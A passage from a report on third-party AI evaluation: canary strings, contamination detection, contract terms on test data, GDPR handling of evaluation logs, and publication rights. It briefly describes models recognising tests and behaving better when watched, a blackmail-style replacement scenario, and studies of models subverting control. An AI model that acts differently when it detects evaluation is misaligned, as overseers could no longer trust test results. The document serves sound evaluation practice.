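A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the string too few times to memorise it, or learned from copies of the questions that left it out. A developer could also delete the string from its training data and keep the questions, and the result would still be negative. *AgentFairBench* describes its canary as "a tripwire, not a contamination test", which seems right.

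### When the canary and the questions get separated

Filtering and detection both rely on the string and the questions travelling together. Often they don't.

| In the data the developer collected | Effect of a canary filter | Detection test if the developer doesn't filter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the canary | Removes the questions | Can reveal the leak |
| Questions without the canary | Misses the questions | Finds nothing |
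| The canary without the questions | Removes a document that may be harmless | Suggests a leak that didn't happen |

If the canary string appears only at the top of items.jsonl, anyone who copies a single question to a forum will leave the string behind. Putting it in every item helps when software copies the questions, but a person who retypes a question won't bother to include 32 meaningless digits.

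The opposite failure occurs when a model learns the canary without seeing the test questions. It could learn the BIG-bench string, for example, from a blog post about evaluations. *AgentFairBench* has the same problem because it uses one canary in its public code repository, in the paper and on every item of its private set. Any developer that collects text from the web could have picked up the public copies, which weakens the paper's argument that the private set must have leaked if a model knows the string and its developer never had access to the repository.

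An evaluator can avoid this by using two strings: a public one that every developer can filter for, and a secret one that appears only inside the test items. If a model reproduces the secret string, the items are the likely source. The evaluator must not give developers the secret string as a filter, because a developer could then remove the evidence and leave any unmarked copies of the questions in the training data.

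The canary can also spoil the test, because a model that has read about canary strings may recognise one in its prompt, conclude that it is being tested and behave better than usual, just as the folder name in AgentHarm could give that test away. The harness can remove the canary before sending the item, but then the filter will miss the copy in the developer's stored traffic. One solution is to send the public canary in a separate request field that the developer's system stores but doesn't show to the model. The secret canary can stay in the item's text if it looks natural. Router error messages often include long serial numbers, so item 37 could contain a random one as its canary, and anyone who copied the messages would copy it too.

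### The dispute over Gemini 3

After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, users found that it could reproduce the BIG-bench canary. One review, *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, took this to mean that Google wasn't filtering for the string aggressively enough, though it noted that the string can appear in other posts. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as other models that could reproduce it. The essay finds the case of Claude Opus 4.5 more mysterious, because Anthropic's public statements often strongly imply that the company filters for canaries.

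Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company chooses not to filter for canary strings and uses other methods to remove test material. The essay argues that these methods are weaker, since Google's training data could still include tests that Google didn't think to exclude, blog posts with a canary that show a model working through test problems, and online discussions of particular questions, such as ornithologists debating the answer to one about hummingbirds.

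Someone with direct knowledge of Gemini (apparently Orr) replied below the essay that Google's filter is the stronger one. It looks for the questions themselves, so it should catch the worked problems and the hummingbird discussion even without a canary. The commenter concedes that the filter isn't perfect and would use both methods.

For well-known public tests, the reply is persuasive. The ornithologists probably wouldn't have added a canary to their discussion, so a canary filter would have missed it. But the reply doesn't cover tests that Google doesn't have. If a transcript of the institute's network test got onto the web, a canary filter could catch it, but a filter that matches known questions couldn't recognise item 37. Third-party evaluators with held-out sets therefore have more to lose from Google's choice than the makers of MMLU do. Using both filters takes little compute compared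 with training a model, though it would also remove some harmless blog posts.

The exchange gives no figures for how much Google's filter catches, so outsiders have to trust that it works well. But it does show that the BIG-bench canary is now weak evidence of whether Gemini was trained on BIG-bench questions. If a developer deliberately leaves the string in its training data, its models may well learn the string even if the developer has removed every question.

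### Looking for contamination without a canary

An evaluator can also check for contamination using the test items themselves. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on the observation that a few items from an unfamiliar test usually help a model predict the next one. If the model has already memorised the test, these items give it no new information and can disrupt its recall.

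To apply the method, called CoDeC, to the network test, the institute would first measure how probable the model finds the text of item 37. It would then put another item, picked at random, in front of item 37 and measure item 37's probability again. After doing this for all 100 items, it would count how many became less probable. If 90 did, the contamination score would be 90%.

Zawalski and colleagues tested this method on 13 models whose training data is public, using datasets that the models had trained on and others published later. In 99.9% of comparisons between a seen and an unseen dataset, the seen one had the higher score. The best of three older methods reached 89.6%. About 100 items are enough for a stable score, so the method suits small tests.

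A high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the test was in the training data, because training on very similar material, such as synthetic questions written to resemble the test, can produce the same result. Detecting such training may also be useful to an evaluator, since it can raise test scores without making the model more capable in general. Unseen datasets can score up to about 60%, so the institute should compare several models on the same items before it accuses anyone. CoDeC also needs token probabilities, and running it means sending every item to the developer again.

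An evaluator can check for leaks without special access by comparing a model's scores on public and private items. Suppose the institute publishes 70 of its 100 items, and a later model passes 47 of those 70 (67%) but only 14 of the 30 held-out items (47%). If the two groups were equally hard and nothing had leaked, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time. With 30 held-out items, the institute can detect only severe contamination.

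### What the agreement should say about test content

Few complete evaluation agreements are public, so outsiders can't tell how many mention canary strings. NIST's announcement of the American centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI mentions neither canaries nor the storage of test questions. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration has declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

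The best-documented protection is a ban on storing test traffic. OpenAI says it has given some evaluators zero data retention, and Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google has long used "zero-logging protocols" and contracts to keep outside evaluators' prompts confidential. Both accounts come from the companies themselves. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice also promise not to store or analyse test traffic without the evaluator's permission. The glossary of the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists "respecting canary strings" as one way to keep test data out of training. Because this is only an example, a developer that filters out test data by another method could still argue that it complies.

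In the table below, the wording in the middle column is a proposal throughout.

| Clause | Possible wording | Documented practice |
|---|---|---|
| No training | The developer will not train or tune any model or filter on test prompts, answers or anything derived from them | The Code's limits on storage and analysis leave little room for training |
| Deletion | The developer stores nothing after serving the answer, or deletes every copy within 30 days and confirms this in writing | OpenAI and Google describe zero retention |
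| Staff review | Only two named security staff may read test traffic, and only to investigate an alert | The Code requires permission for analysis |
| Canaries on copies | Both parties keep the canary strings on every copy they store or share | Test makers add canaries, and the Code mentions respecting them |
| Canary for each recipient | The evaluator may mark each recipient's copy with a different string | None; a proposal |
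| Transcript approval | Neither party releases a transcript until the evaluator has checked it for test content | OpenAI's contracts require its permission to disclose an unreleased model's outputs |
| Notice of leaks | Each party reports a leak within two business days, listing the items, dates and recipients | None; a proposal |

A promise not to train on test traffic is weaker than a promise not to store it. A developer that promises only not to train could keep the test questions for years, and an employee unaware of the agreement might include them in a training set by mistake. The no-training clause is still useful if the developer insists on keeping records for a time, for example to investigate misuse. It should cover derived material, because a developer could otherwise ask a model to write 1,000 similar questions and train on those. Cheng and colleagues list a ban on derivative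 data among the ways to protect a test.

An evaluator may have a good reason to make an exception. If it finds prompts that get round a safety filter, the developer will want to train the filter on them, which would benefit the public. The evaluator can permit this for the prompts it reports, but it then needs new ones for the retest, because retesting with the old prompts would establish only that the filter recognises them.

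Limits on staff review matter most for dangerous subjects. Questions about weapons are likely to trigger the developer's misuse alarms, which may send them to a human reviewer. The agreement should let the security team review flagged questions but keep them away from staff who train models or prepare models for tests. Some transcripts also contain personal data, which raises a separate issue of who may read them.

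A different canary for each recipient can help trace a leak. Suppose the institute sends its items to three developers and two subcontractors, each with its own secret string, and a new model has memorized the fourth recipient's string. The leak probably began with that recipient's copy. This doesn't prove misconduct, since someone may have broken into the recipient's computers. A recipient who found the string could also have removed it. Checking all five strings means running five tests instead of one, so the institute should divide its significance threshold by five.

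The institute can use the same technique to partly check the no-training promise. It can put a secret string in the items it sends to one developer and nowhere else, then run the detection test on that developer's next model. A positive result would be strong evidence that the developer had trained on the traffic, provided the institute hadn't leaked the items itself. A negative result would be only weak evidence that it hadn't, because models don't memorise everything in their training data.

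The developer also has to get the evaluator's approval before publishing transcripts, because it may want to include a striking example from an outside test in a report on a new model. The evaluator should check only for test content, so that approval doesn't become a veto over criticism. Subcontractors and the company that runs the judge model need to accept the same terms as the main parties.

Notifying the institute promptly makes a leak much less harmful. If the institute learns on Monday that items 1 to 20 are on a public website, it can withdraw them before testing the next model. It can also recalculate an earlier score without them, because its logs hold the result for every item. If it learns a year later, it may already have published several inflated scores and will have to work out which ones to correct.

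### Held-out sets and NIST's blind tests

Showing a question to as few people as possible protects it best. The AAIMES Network recommends that test makers withhold some items, both to check the public items and to guarantee at least one uncontaminated measurement. It suggests that impartial third parties, such as the government institutes, hold these sets. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. Since a developer can generate synthetic training questions from whatever is public, the network concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the items will substantially reduce the risk.

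In July 2026, NIST launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see (NIST, 2026). Researchers and other data providers supply an original dataset and a task. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. Data providers learn how leading models perform on their task without publishing the data or running the test themselves.

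AITE is still very small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests: reading measurements from tiny semiconductor devices called quantum dots (641 trials), checking variants in human genomes (10,000 trials), and recognising public safety events in images (3,000 trials). The only entry in its table of models is "Example Model 1". NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret. It also warns against assuming that a model will do equally well on new data and tasks.

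AITE could be a useful example for the American and British institutes, though it doesn't replace their work, because none of the three tests measures a dangerous capability. If the developer's model runs inside the tester's environment, the questions never reach the developer's servers, and nobody has to rely on a promise to delete them. But this requires developers to send out their weights, which most guard closely. Double-blind testing, which keeps both the weights and the questions private, may eventually remove that obstacle.

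A private test can still leak information through the scores it reports. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, all with a true pass rate of 61%, to a private 100-item test. If luck affects each version independently, the best of them will score about 70% on average. The developer can then release that version and advertise its score. Limiting the number of submissions would help, as would requiring the tester to publish every result.

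The main drawback of a held-out set is that outsiders can't find its mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues could find faults in half the tasks of τ-Bench Airline only because they had the tasks. One practitioner in each field reviewed the 48 public cases in *AgentFairBench*, and the reviewers agreed with the difficulty labels on 40. The triage reviewer objected to the task's design, because triage ranks patients by priority and doesn't reject them. Another 36 cases, which are private, were built to the same specification and may well have similar faults, but readers can't check. Readers can use published hashes to confirm that nobody has swapped the private cases since, but not that the labels are right.

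For some tests, the quality of the questions matters more than their secrecy. If an error in the answer key could make a dangerous model look safe, the evaluator should accept some risk of leaks and let outside experts read the questions. If the questions are easy to mark and expensive to replace, it makes sense to keep nearly all of them private.

An evaluator can reduce the conflict by retiring test items at random and publishing them. Suppose the institute had a bank of 300 network problems and published 30 of them each year, after it had finished using them. It must draw the 30 by lot, because it would be tempted to pick the best ones if it chose them itself. If outside experts found faults in 3 of the 30, they could estimate that about 10% of the whole bank was faulty, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 27%. The institute would have to write 30 new problems a year to keep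 the bank at the same size.

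## Handling personal data in evaluation logs

Evaluation logs often contain information about real people, even if nobody meant to collect it. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to these logs, and Britain has its own version, the UK GDPR. Both define personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which covers much more than names. For example, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of EU regulators, says in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that describing someone as wearing a black suit and walking a dog identifies them if nobody else on the street fits that description.

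### Where personal data comes from

| Source | What the log may contain | How to collect less |
|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | A user's name, illness or employer | Take a small sample, or write synthetic conversations |
| Human test-takers | Answers, scores and working times | Give participants codes before they start |
| Graders | Marks and written comments | Record each grader's code and qualifications |
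| Red-team members, who try to make the model misbehave | Account names and attempted attacks | Use project accounts and keep the list of users elsewhere |
| Internal documents | Staff names in messages and incident reports | Ask for job titles instead |
| Web pages an agent opens | Profiles, reviews and home addresses | Give the agent a practice copy of the web |
| The model's memory | True or false claims about people in its training data | Avoid questions about private individuals unless the test needs them |

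Evaluators can easily overlook the model's memory, because a transcript may contain personal data even if the prompt had none. A model asked about a local dentist might recite the dentist's home address, or invent a phone number that happens to belong to someone else. Staff names need care for a different reason, since an employee's candid remark could damage their career. (Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has a specific rule on employees' statements.)

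Real conversations contain identifiers fairly often. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) found phone numbers in 0.41% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. At that rate, 20,000 transcripts would include about 82 with a phone number, before counting names, addresses or other identifiers.

### What the agreement has to settle

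The parties need to work out who is a controller and who is a processor. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. If a developer pays a company to mark user conversations against the developer's rubric, the company is a processor. If an institute chooses its own questions and methods, it is a controller, and the developer remains a controller of its own copy. Organisations that decide together why and how to use the data are joint controllers and have to divide the duties between them.

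Whether a party is a controller or a processor depends on what it does, whatever the contract calls it. In most third-party evaluations, it seems better to treat the developer and the evaluator as separate controllers. A developer might prefer the evaluator to be a processor, because a processor must follow the controller's instructions, including instructions to delete data, but an evaluator that handles all its evidence on the developer's instructions is hardly independent.

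Each controller needs a stated purpose and a legal basis, which is a ground the law recognizes for using personal data. Consent can work for paid test-takers and graders. A government institute may be able to rely on its public task, and a nonprofit on its legitimate interests if people's rights don't outweigh them. Using health information or political opinions requires an additional justification.

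User conversations are harder, because people wrote them to get help, not to take part in an evaluation. The developer has to check that sharing them is compatible with the purpose it collected them for. The law makes some allowances for scientific research. The EDPB has drafted guidelines on how these allowances work, which were open for comment until 25 June, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes clear that commercial research can count as scientific. An evaluator that wants to use these allowances should write down why its test is research and not, say, a product check for a client.

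A transfer means making personal data available in another country. If an evaluator in California reads a log stored in Dublin, regulators treat that as a transfer even if nobody copies a file. The parties then need either an official decision that the other country protects data adequately or another safeguard, usually standard contract clauses. The agreement should therefore list the countries where people will read the logs as well as those where the servers are.

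The law allows a controller to keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose for holding it requires, but the parties can set two retention periods in the agreement so that the logs stay available to checkers for longer. For example, the institute might keep the original transcripts until six months after publication, to allow for corrections, and a version without identifiers for three years. Deletion has to cover backups and subcontractors' copies. The agreement should also name the person who answers individuals' deletion requests and tells the other party about them.

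A personal data breach is a security failure that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, such as a stolen laptop or an email sent to the wrong address. A controller generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. A 24-hour limit for telling the other party would give that party time to find out whose data was in the logs.

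### Why coded logs can still be personal data

Pseudonymisation means replacing identifiers with codes and separately storing the key, the list that links codes to people. If Maria Jensen appears in a log as "User 118", the log is still personal data for anyone who holds the key, because they can look her up. Data is anonymous if nobody who has it can realistically identify the people in it, and the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data.

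The harder case is a recipient without the key. The EU's highest court considered such a recipient in EDPS v SRB in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would get their data.

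According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in all cases, because pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the Single Resolution Board's duty to inform people depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected their comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could do so later. The court also held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, and sent the case back to a lower court for a new decision. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions. British courts may take the judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

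A developer should tell its users that outside evaluators may receive their conversations, even if it removes the names first. A grader's written comments are probably personal data about the grader. Whether the coded log is personal data for the evaluator depends on the evaluator's role and its realistic means of identifying people.

The EDPB draft makes it difficult to rely on codes alone. A processor has to treat data as personal if the controller can identify the people in it, so not having the key helps only an independent evaluator. A contractual promise not to identify anyone isn't equivalent to a legal ban and can only supplement technical protections. The recipient's means of identifying people also include any it could easily hire someone else to use. Transcripts are especially difficult because people describe themselves in them. If User 118 writes that she is the only vet on a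 small island, the evaluator can find her with just a search engine.

The EU may change some of these rules. The European Commission proposed that information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if a later recipient could (quoted in National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR*, 2026). In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU institutions' regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), urged lawmakers to reject the change.

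The Council of the EU, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), announced its negotiating position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data is personal. Controllers would have to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk, within 96 hours. The campaign group noyb, however, argues in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* that the Council's text narrows the definition, so that user IDs would regularly fall outside the law. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* also reports that the definition stays, so noyb may be describing the effect it expects from the new article.

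None of this is law yet. In July, Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, opposed changing the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). As of 24 November, negotiations were still waiting for Parliament to adopt a position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). An agreement signed now should follow the current rules and state when the parties will review it.

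### Removing identifiers from a log

The evaluator should first collect less personal data, because an identifier that never enters the log can't leak from it. The evaluator should then replace real records with synthetic ones if the claim being tested allows it. Invented emails are fine for testing whether a model can find the date of a meeting. Invented messages are much weaker evidence of how a model treats distressed users, because whoever writes them may not know what distressed users say.

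Synthetic records can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. Scale's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That* describes a scenario built from invented office emails, in which a model learns that it will be replaced and that a colleague is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 recognised the scenario as a test, and did so again after Scale had another model change all the names. Its reasoning stopped mentioning a test only after Scale had added unrelated emails and made the incriminating ones subtler. This was a single scenario, but it suggests that including ordinary, unrelated records matters more than using realistic names.

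The evaluator runs the remaining real records through a detector, a program that searches text for names, phone numbers and other identifiers. Each identifier is then replaced with an invented one of the same type, and the replacement stays the same throughout the log, so "Maria Jensen" might always become "Helen Marsh". Staff then read a sample by hand. They should encrypt the key that links the invented identifiers to the real ones and store it on a separate system, controlled by people who don't analyse the logs. They should delete the key when the retention period for the original transcripts ends. Even after that, the log isn't anonymous if other details in it could identify someone, such as a description of a person as the only vet on an island.

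### How much the detectors miss

Recall is the most important measure for privacy. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) defines it as the share of unsafe terms that the software correctly identifies. If 400 of an institute's 20,000 transcripts contain one identifier each, a detector with 95% recall finds 380 of the identifiers and leaves 20 people's details exposed.

More transcripts remain exposed if each contains several identifiers. If each of the 400 transcripts contains five, and the detector has an independent 95% chance of catching each identifier, it catches all five in only 77% of the transcripts (0.95⁵), leaving about 90 with at least one identifier exposed. The EDPB draft also advises treating a mixed dataset as personal data unless the holder handles the personal part separately, so even 20 missed identifiers could keep all 20,000 transcripts under the GDPR.

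Recall in published tests is often well below 95%. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, compared language models with Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that many researchers use as a baseline. Presidio's recall was 7% on the most sensitive identifiers and 2% on identifiers that appeared in partial form. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured about 75% recall for Presidio on tutoring conversations. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured 63% recall for OpenAI's privacy-filter on 100 synthetic examples, and non-English addresses were the largest group of misses.

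The table applies these rates to the 400 transcripts, assuming one identifier in each. The tests used different text and different types of identifier, so the table isn't a ranking of the tools.

| Detector and test | Recall | Transcripts exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, most sensitive identifiers in *REDACT* | 77% | 92 |
| Presidio, maths tutoring | 75% | 101 |
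| GPT-4.1, most sensitive identifiers in *REDACT* | 74% | 104 |
| OpenAI's privacy-filter, synthetic examples | 63% | 149 |
| Presidio, most sensitive identifiers in *REDACT* | 7% | 372 |

Much better results have been reported for some tools. *SurrogateShield* (2026) introduces a tool that replaces identifiers with realistic substitutes and reports no leaks in 1,124 queries. The tool's own developers ran that test, and even on similar queries the result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 0.3%. An evaluator should expect worse results on text unlike the test queries, such as router logs or Danish emails.

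The detector's sensitivity setting also limits how many transcripts with personal data it can catch. If the institute let it flag only 0.1% of the 20,000 transcripts to save staff time, it could flag 20. At the WildChat rate, about 82 transcripts would contain phone numbers, so the detector would miss most of them even if every flag were correct.

Checking a small sample by hand can easily miss the remaining identifiers when they are rare. In the 95% example, the 20 missed transcripts are among roughly 19,600 that the detector didn't flag. Staff who read 500 of these at random have about a 60% chance of finding none of the 20. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to read about 2,700.

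It makes more sense to read mostly the riskiest transcripts, such as those where an agent opened a web page or a user pasted in a document. The institute can also plant 200 invented identifiers in copies of its own transcripts and count how many the detector finds. If it finds 190, its recall on the planted identifiers is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 98%. The planted identifiers should include misspelled names and foreign addresses, or the test will be too easy.

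### When replacing text changes the score

Removing identifiers can ruin a question such as item 37 of the invented network test, where two machines share one address. A detector might well remove network addresses because they can identify people. If it changes every address to "[ADDRESS]", all the machines appear to share one. If it gives each occurrence a new random address, the fault disappears and a correct answer looks wrong. Replacing each address with its own substitute, used every time that address occurs, preserves the fault, provided that addresses on the same local network get substitutes that also share a local network. The rubric needs the same replacements as the transcript, or the judge model will check for an address that no longer appears.

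Detectors also remove harmless text. In the maths tutoring study, only about 25% of the passages Presidio flagged were identifiers. It often mistook mathematical notation for personal information. A student's answer of 555 0142 might be a phone number or a large integer, and a judge can't mark the answer if the software has replaced it.

False alarms increase the number of transcripts whose scores could change. If only a quarter of the transcripts the detector flags contain an identifier, correctly flagging 380 means altering 1,520. The other 18,480 are unchanged, so a fixed scoring script must give them the same scores. Removing identifiers can therefore move the overall score by at most 7.6 percentage points, and probably by far less. Publishing the number of altered transcripts lets outside checkers calculate this limit without revealing anything about the people in the transcripts.

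To measure how the replacements affect re-scoring, someone with access to the originals can have the same judge mark 500 original transcripts twice and their altered versions once. The second marking of the originals is needed because the judge's marks vary anyway. If 5 marks change between the two markings of the originals and 30 change between the originals and the altered versions, the replacements probably caused about 25 of the changes. Staff should read the 30 transcripts to see what information the judge was missing.

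A re-run needs its own test, because the model may respond differently to the replaced text. The evaluator can run both versions of 200 items on the same model snapshot. Suppose 150 items pass both times, 30 fail both times, 14 pass only with the original text and 6 pass only with the replacements. The score drops by 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 8 points to no change. With a tolerance of 5 points, the result would be inconclusive, because the interval includes drops both smaller and larger than 5 points.

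When a re-run uses labels such as "[PERSON_3]", the model may also make up labels of its own. If it writes "[PERSON_9]" when the key has only eight people, a scoring script that restores the names will have no name to insert. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) measures how well software can restore the original names after a language model has answered, and counts made-up labels separately. Realistic replacement names avoid this problem, but a model may have associations with the new name that it didn't have with the old one.

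### Checking real use without customer data

Some agreements avoid most of these problems by excluding customer data, as Anthropic's arrangement with METR does, according to Reuters. This protects users and doesn't affect most tests of what a model can do. But without that data, an evaluator can't directly measure how often a model misbehaves with real customers, or notice problems nobody thought to test for. Collections such as WildChat can fill part of the gap, though people who agree to share their chats may well avoid the most sensitive topics.

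Aggregate queries can recover some of the information lost by excluding customer conversations. The evaluator writes instructions for a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. The developer runs it on customer conversations and returns only the totals. The evaluator could learn, for example, how often the model discouraged users from seeing a doctor, without reading any conversations.

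The totals can be badly wrong if the behaviour is rare. Suppose it occurs in 100 of a million conversations, and the classifier catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 10,100 conversations, only 90 of them correctly. A second, more accurate classifier should therefore narrow down the flagged conversations, and someone has to read a sample of those that remain. The evaluator can also use test accounts to hold 50 conversations that show the behaviour, without telling the developer which accounts they are, and ask for totals before and after. This checks both the classifier and whether the developer ran it on all the data.

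Even totals can expose a person. If 57 employees of a company had a flagged conversation and the total without the chief accountant is 56, the evaluator can tell that the chief accountant had one. Suppressing totals below ten doesn't prevent this, since both totals are larger. The developer has to refuse pairs of queries whose groups differ by only a few people, or add a small random error to each total.

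Evaluators can also use queries to find only what they already suspect. Bucknall and colleagues make this point about training data, where asking whether a dataset contains a particular item can reveal a copyright violation but is a poor way to explore for harmful content. For customer conversations, a reasonable supplement would be supervised access, in which an evaluator could read 500 random conversations at the developer's office after software had replaced the identifiers, and take away only notes that a privacy officer had checked. The evaluator would have a more than 99% chance of seeing a problem that affects 1% of conversations, but only about a 5% chance of seeing one that affects 1 in 10,000.

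This is still a use of personal data, so it needs a legal basis and a notice to users. If the developer refuses both methods, the evaluator's report should attribute any figures about real use to the developer.

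## Agreeing who decides what is published

An evaluator can get all the access it asked for and still not be free to report what it found. The agreement therefore has to specify who decides what goes into the public report, because what is published largely determines how much an outsider can check.

### Four rules, from approval to free publication

A developer has the most power when the evaluator needs its approval to publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before, while they learn how its models operate.

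Readers of an approved report can check any figures and transcripts it contains, but they can't check what the developer blocked. Suppose a developer commissions ten evaluations, four go badly, and it approves only the other six reports. Even if all six are accurate, readers may conclude that the developer passed every test. If each evaluation were entered in a public list before it started, readers could at least see that four reports were missing.

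When review is limited to accuracy and confidentiality, the developer corrects mistakes in a draft and removes confidential material, while the evaluator writes the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) worked roughly this way. METR sent the participating companies a draft a week before publication to give them notice, not to ask for approval. The companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note, so readers can't tell how much evidence is missing. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through, which gave it some leverage even without a right of approval.

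A developer's comments on a draft can also change the impression a report gives without removing any facts. After OpenAI commented on METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face incident, the evaluators edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They say that, apart from the redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. Publishing the developer's comments with the evaluator's replies, as some scientific journals do with peer reviews, would let readers judge such edits.

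The agreement can limit redactions to listed categories, such as customer data, so that the developer can't remove an error rate just because it is embarrassing. If the evaluator also marks each redaction and the reason for it, readers can see where evidence is missing and check the rest. This works only if the categories are narrow. "Customer data" is fairly clear, but "commercially sensitive information" could cover almost any number in a report.

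With free publication, the evaluator alone decides what to publish, perhaps after giving the developer notice. Readers could then receive the whole reproducibility bundle, except for anything the evaluator withholds as hazardous or personal. But an evaluator with this right may still choose to publish less. METR and Redwood said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

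A report without redactions can also depend on hidden evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses part of a risk report by Anthropic. METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on, but Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see, including an internal survey on how staff used the model. METR tries to mark each of its conclusions that draws on non-public evidence, and any evaluator could do the same under any of these rules.

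### The agreements of 2026

OpenAI tried out an embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring agents. Reuters reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, though they expected greater transparency in future. If the summary doesn't mention a subject, readers can't tell whether the evaluators found nothing, left it out for brevity or had to remove it.

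In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators get deep access to information the company keeps from the public, and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

Reuters describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far.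 METR's team has company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but accounts differ on how it protects confidential information. Reuters reports that METR isn't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News, summarising a TechCrunch article, gives the same three as examples of what Anthropic can have removed from a report. An evaluator can tell readers how much an omission matters only if it has seen the omitted material.

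On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will receive code, training data, results from training runs and access to intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates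 a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. A second METR assessment, on monitoring, has only preliminary agreement. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of what it learns.

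Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, working with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In the table, "unclear" means that neither the companies' statements nor the press coverage settles the point.

| Agreement | Access | Excluded information | Developer's redaction rights | Evaluator's right to disclose redactions | Who approves staff contacts |
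|---|---|---|---|---|---|
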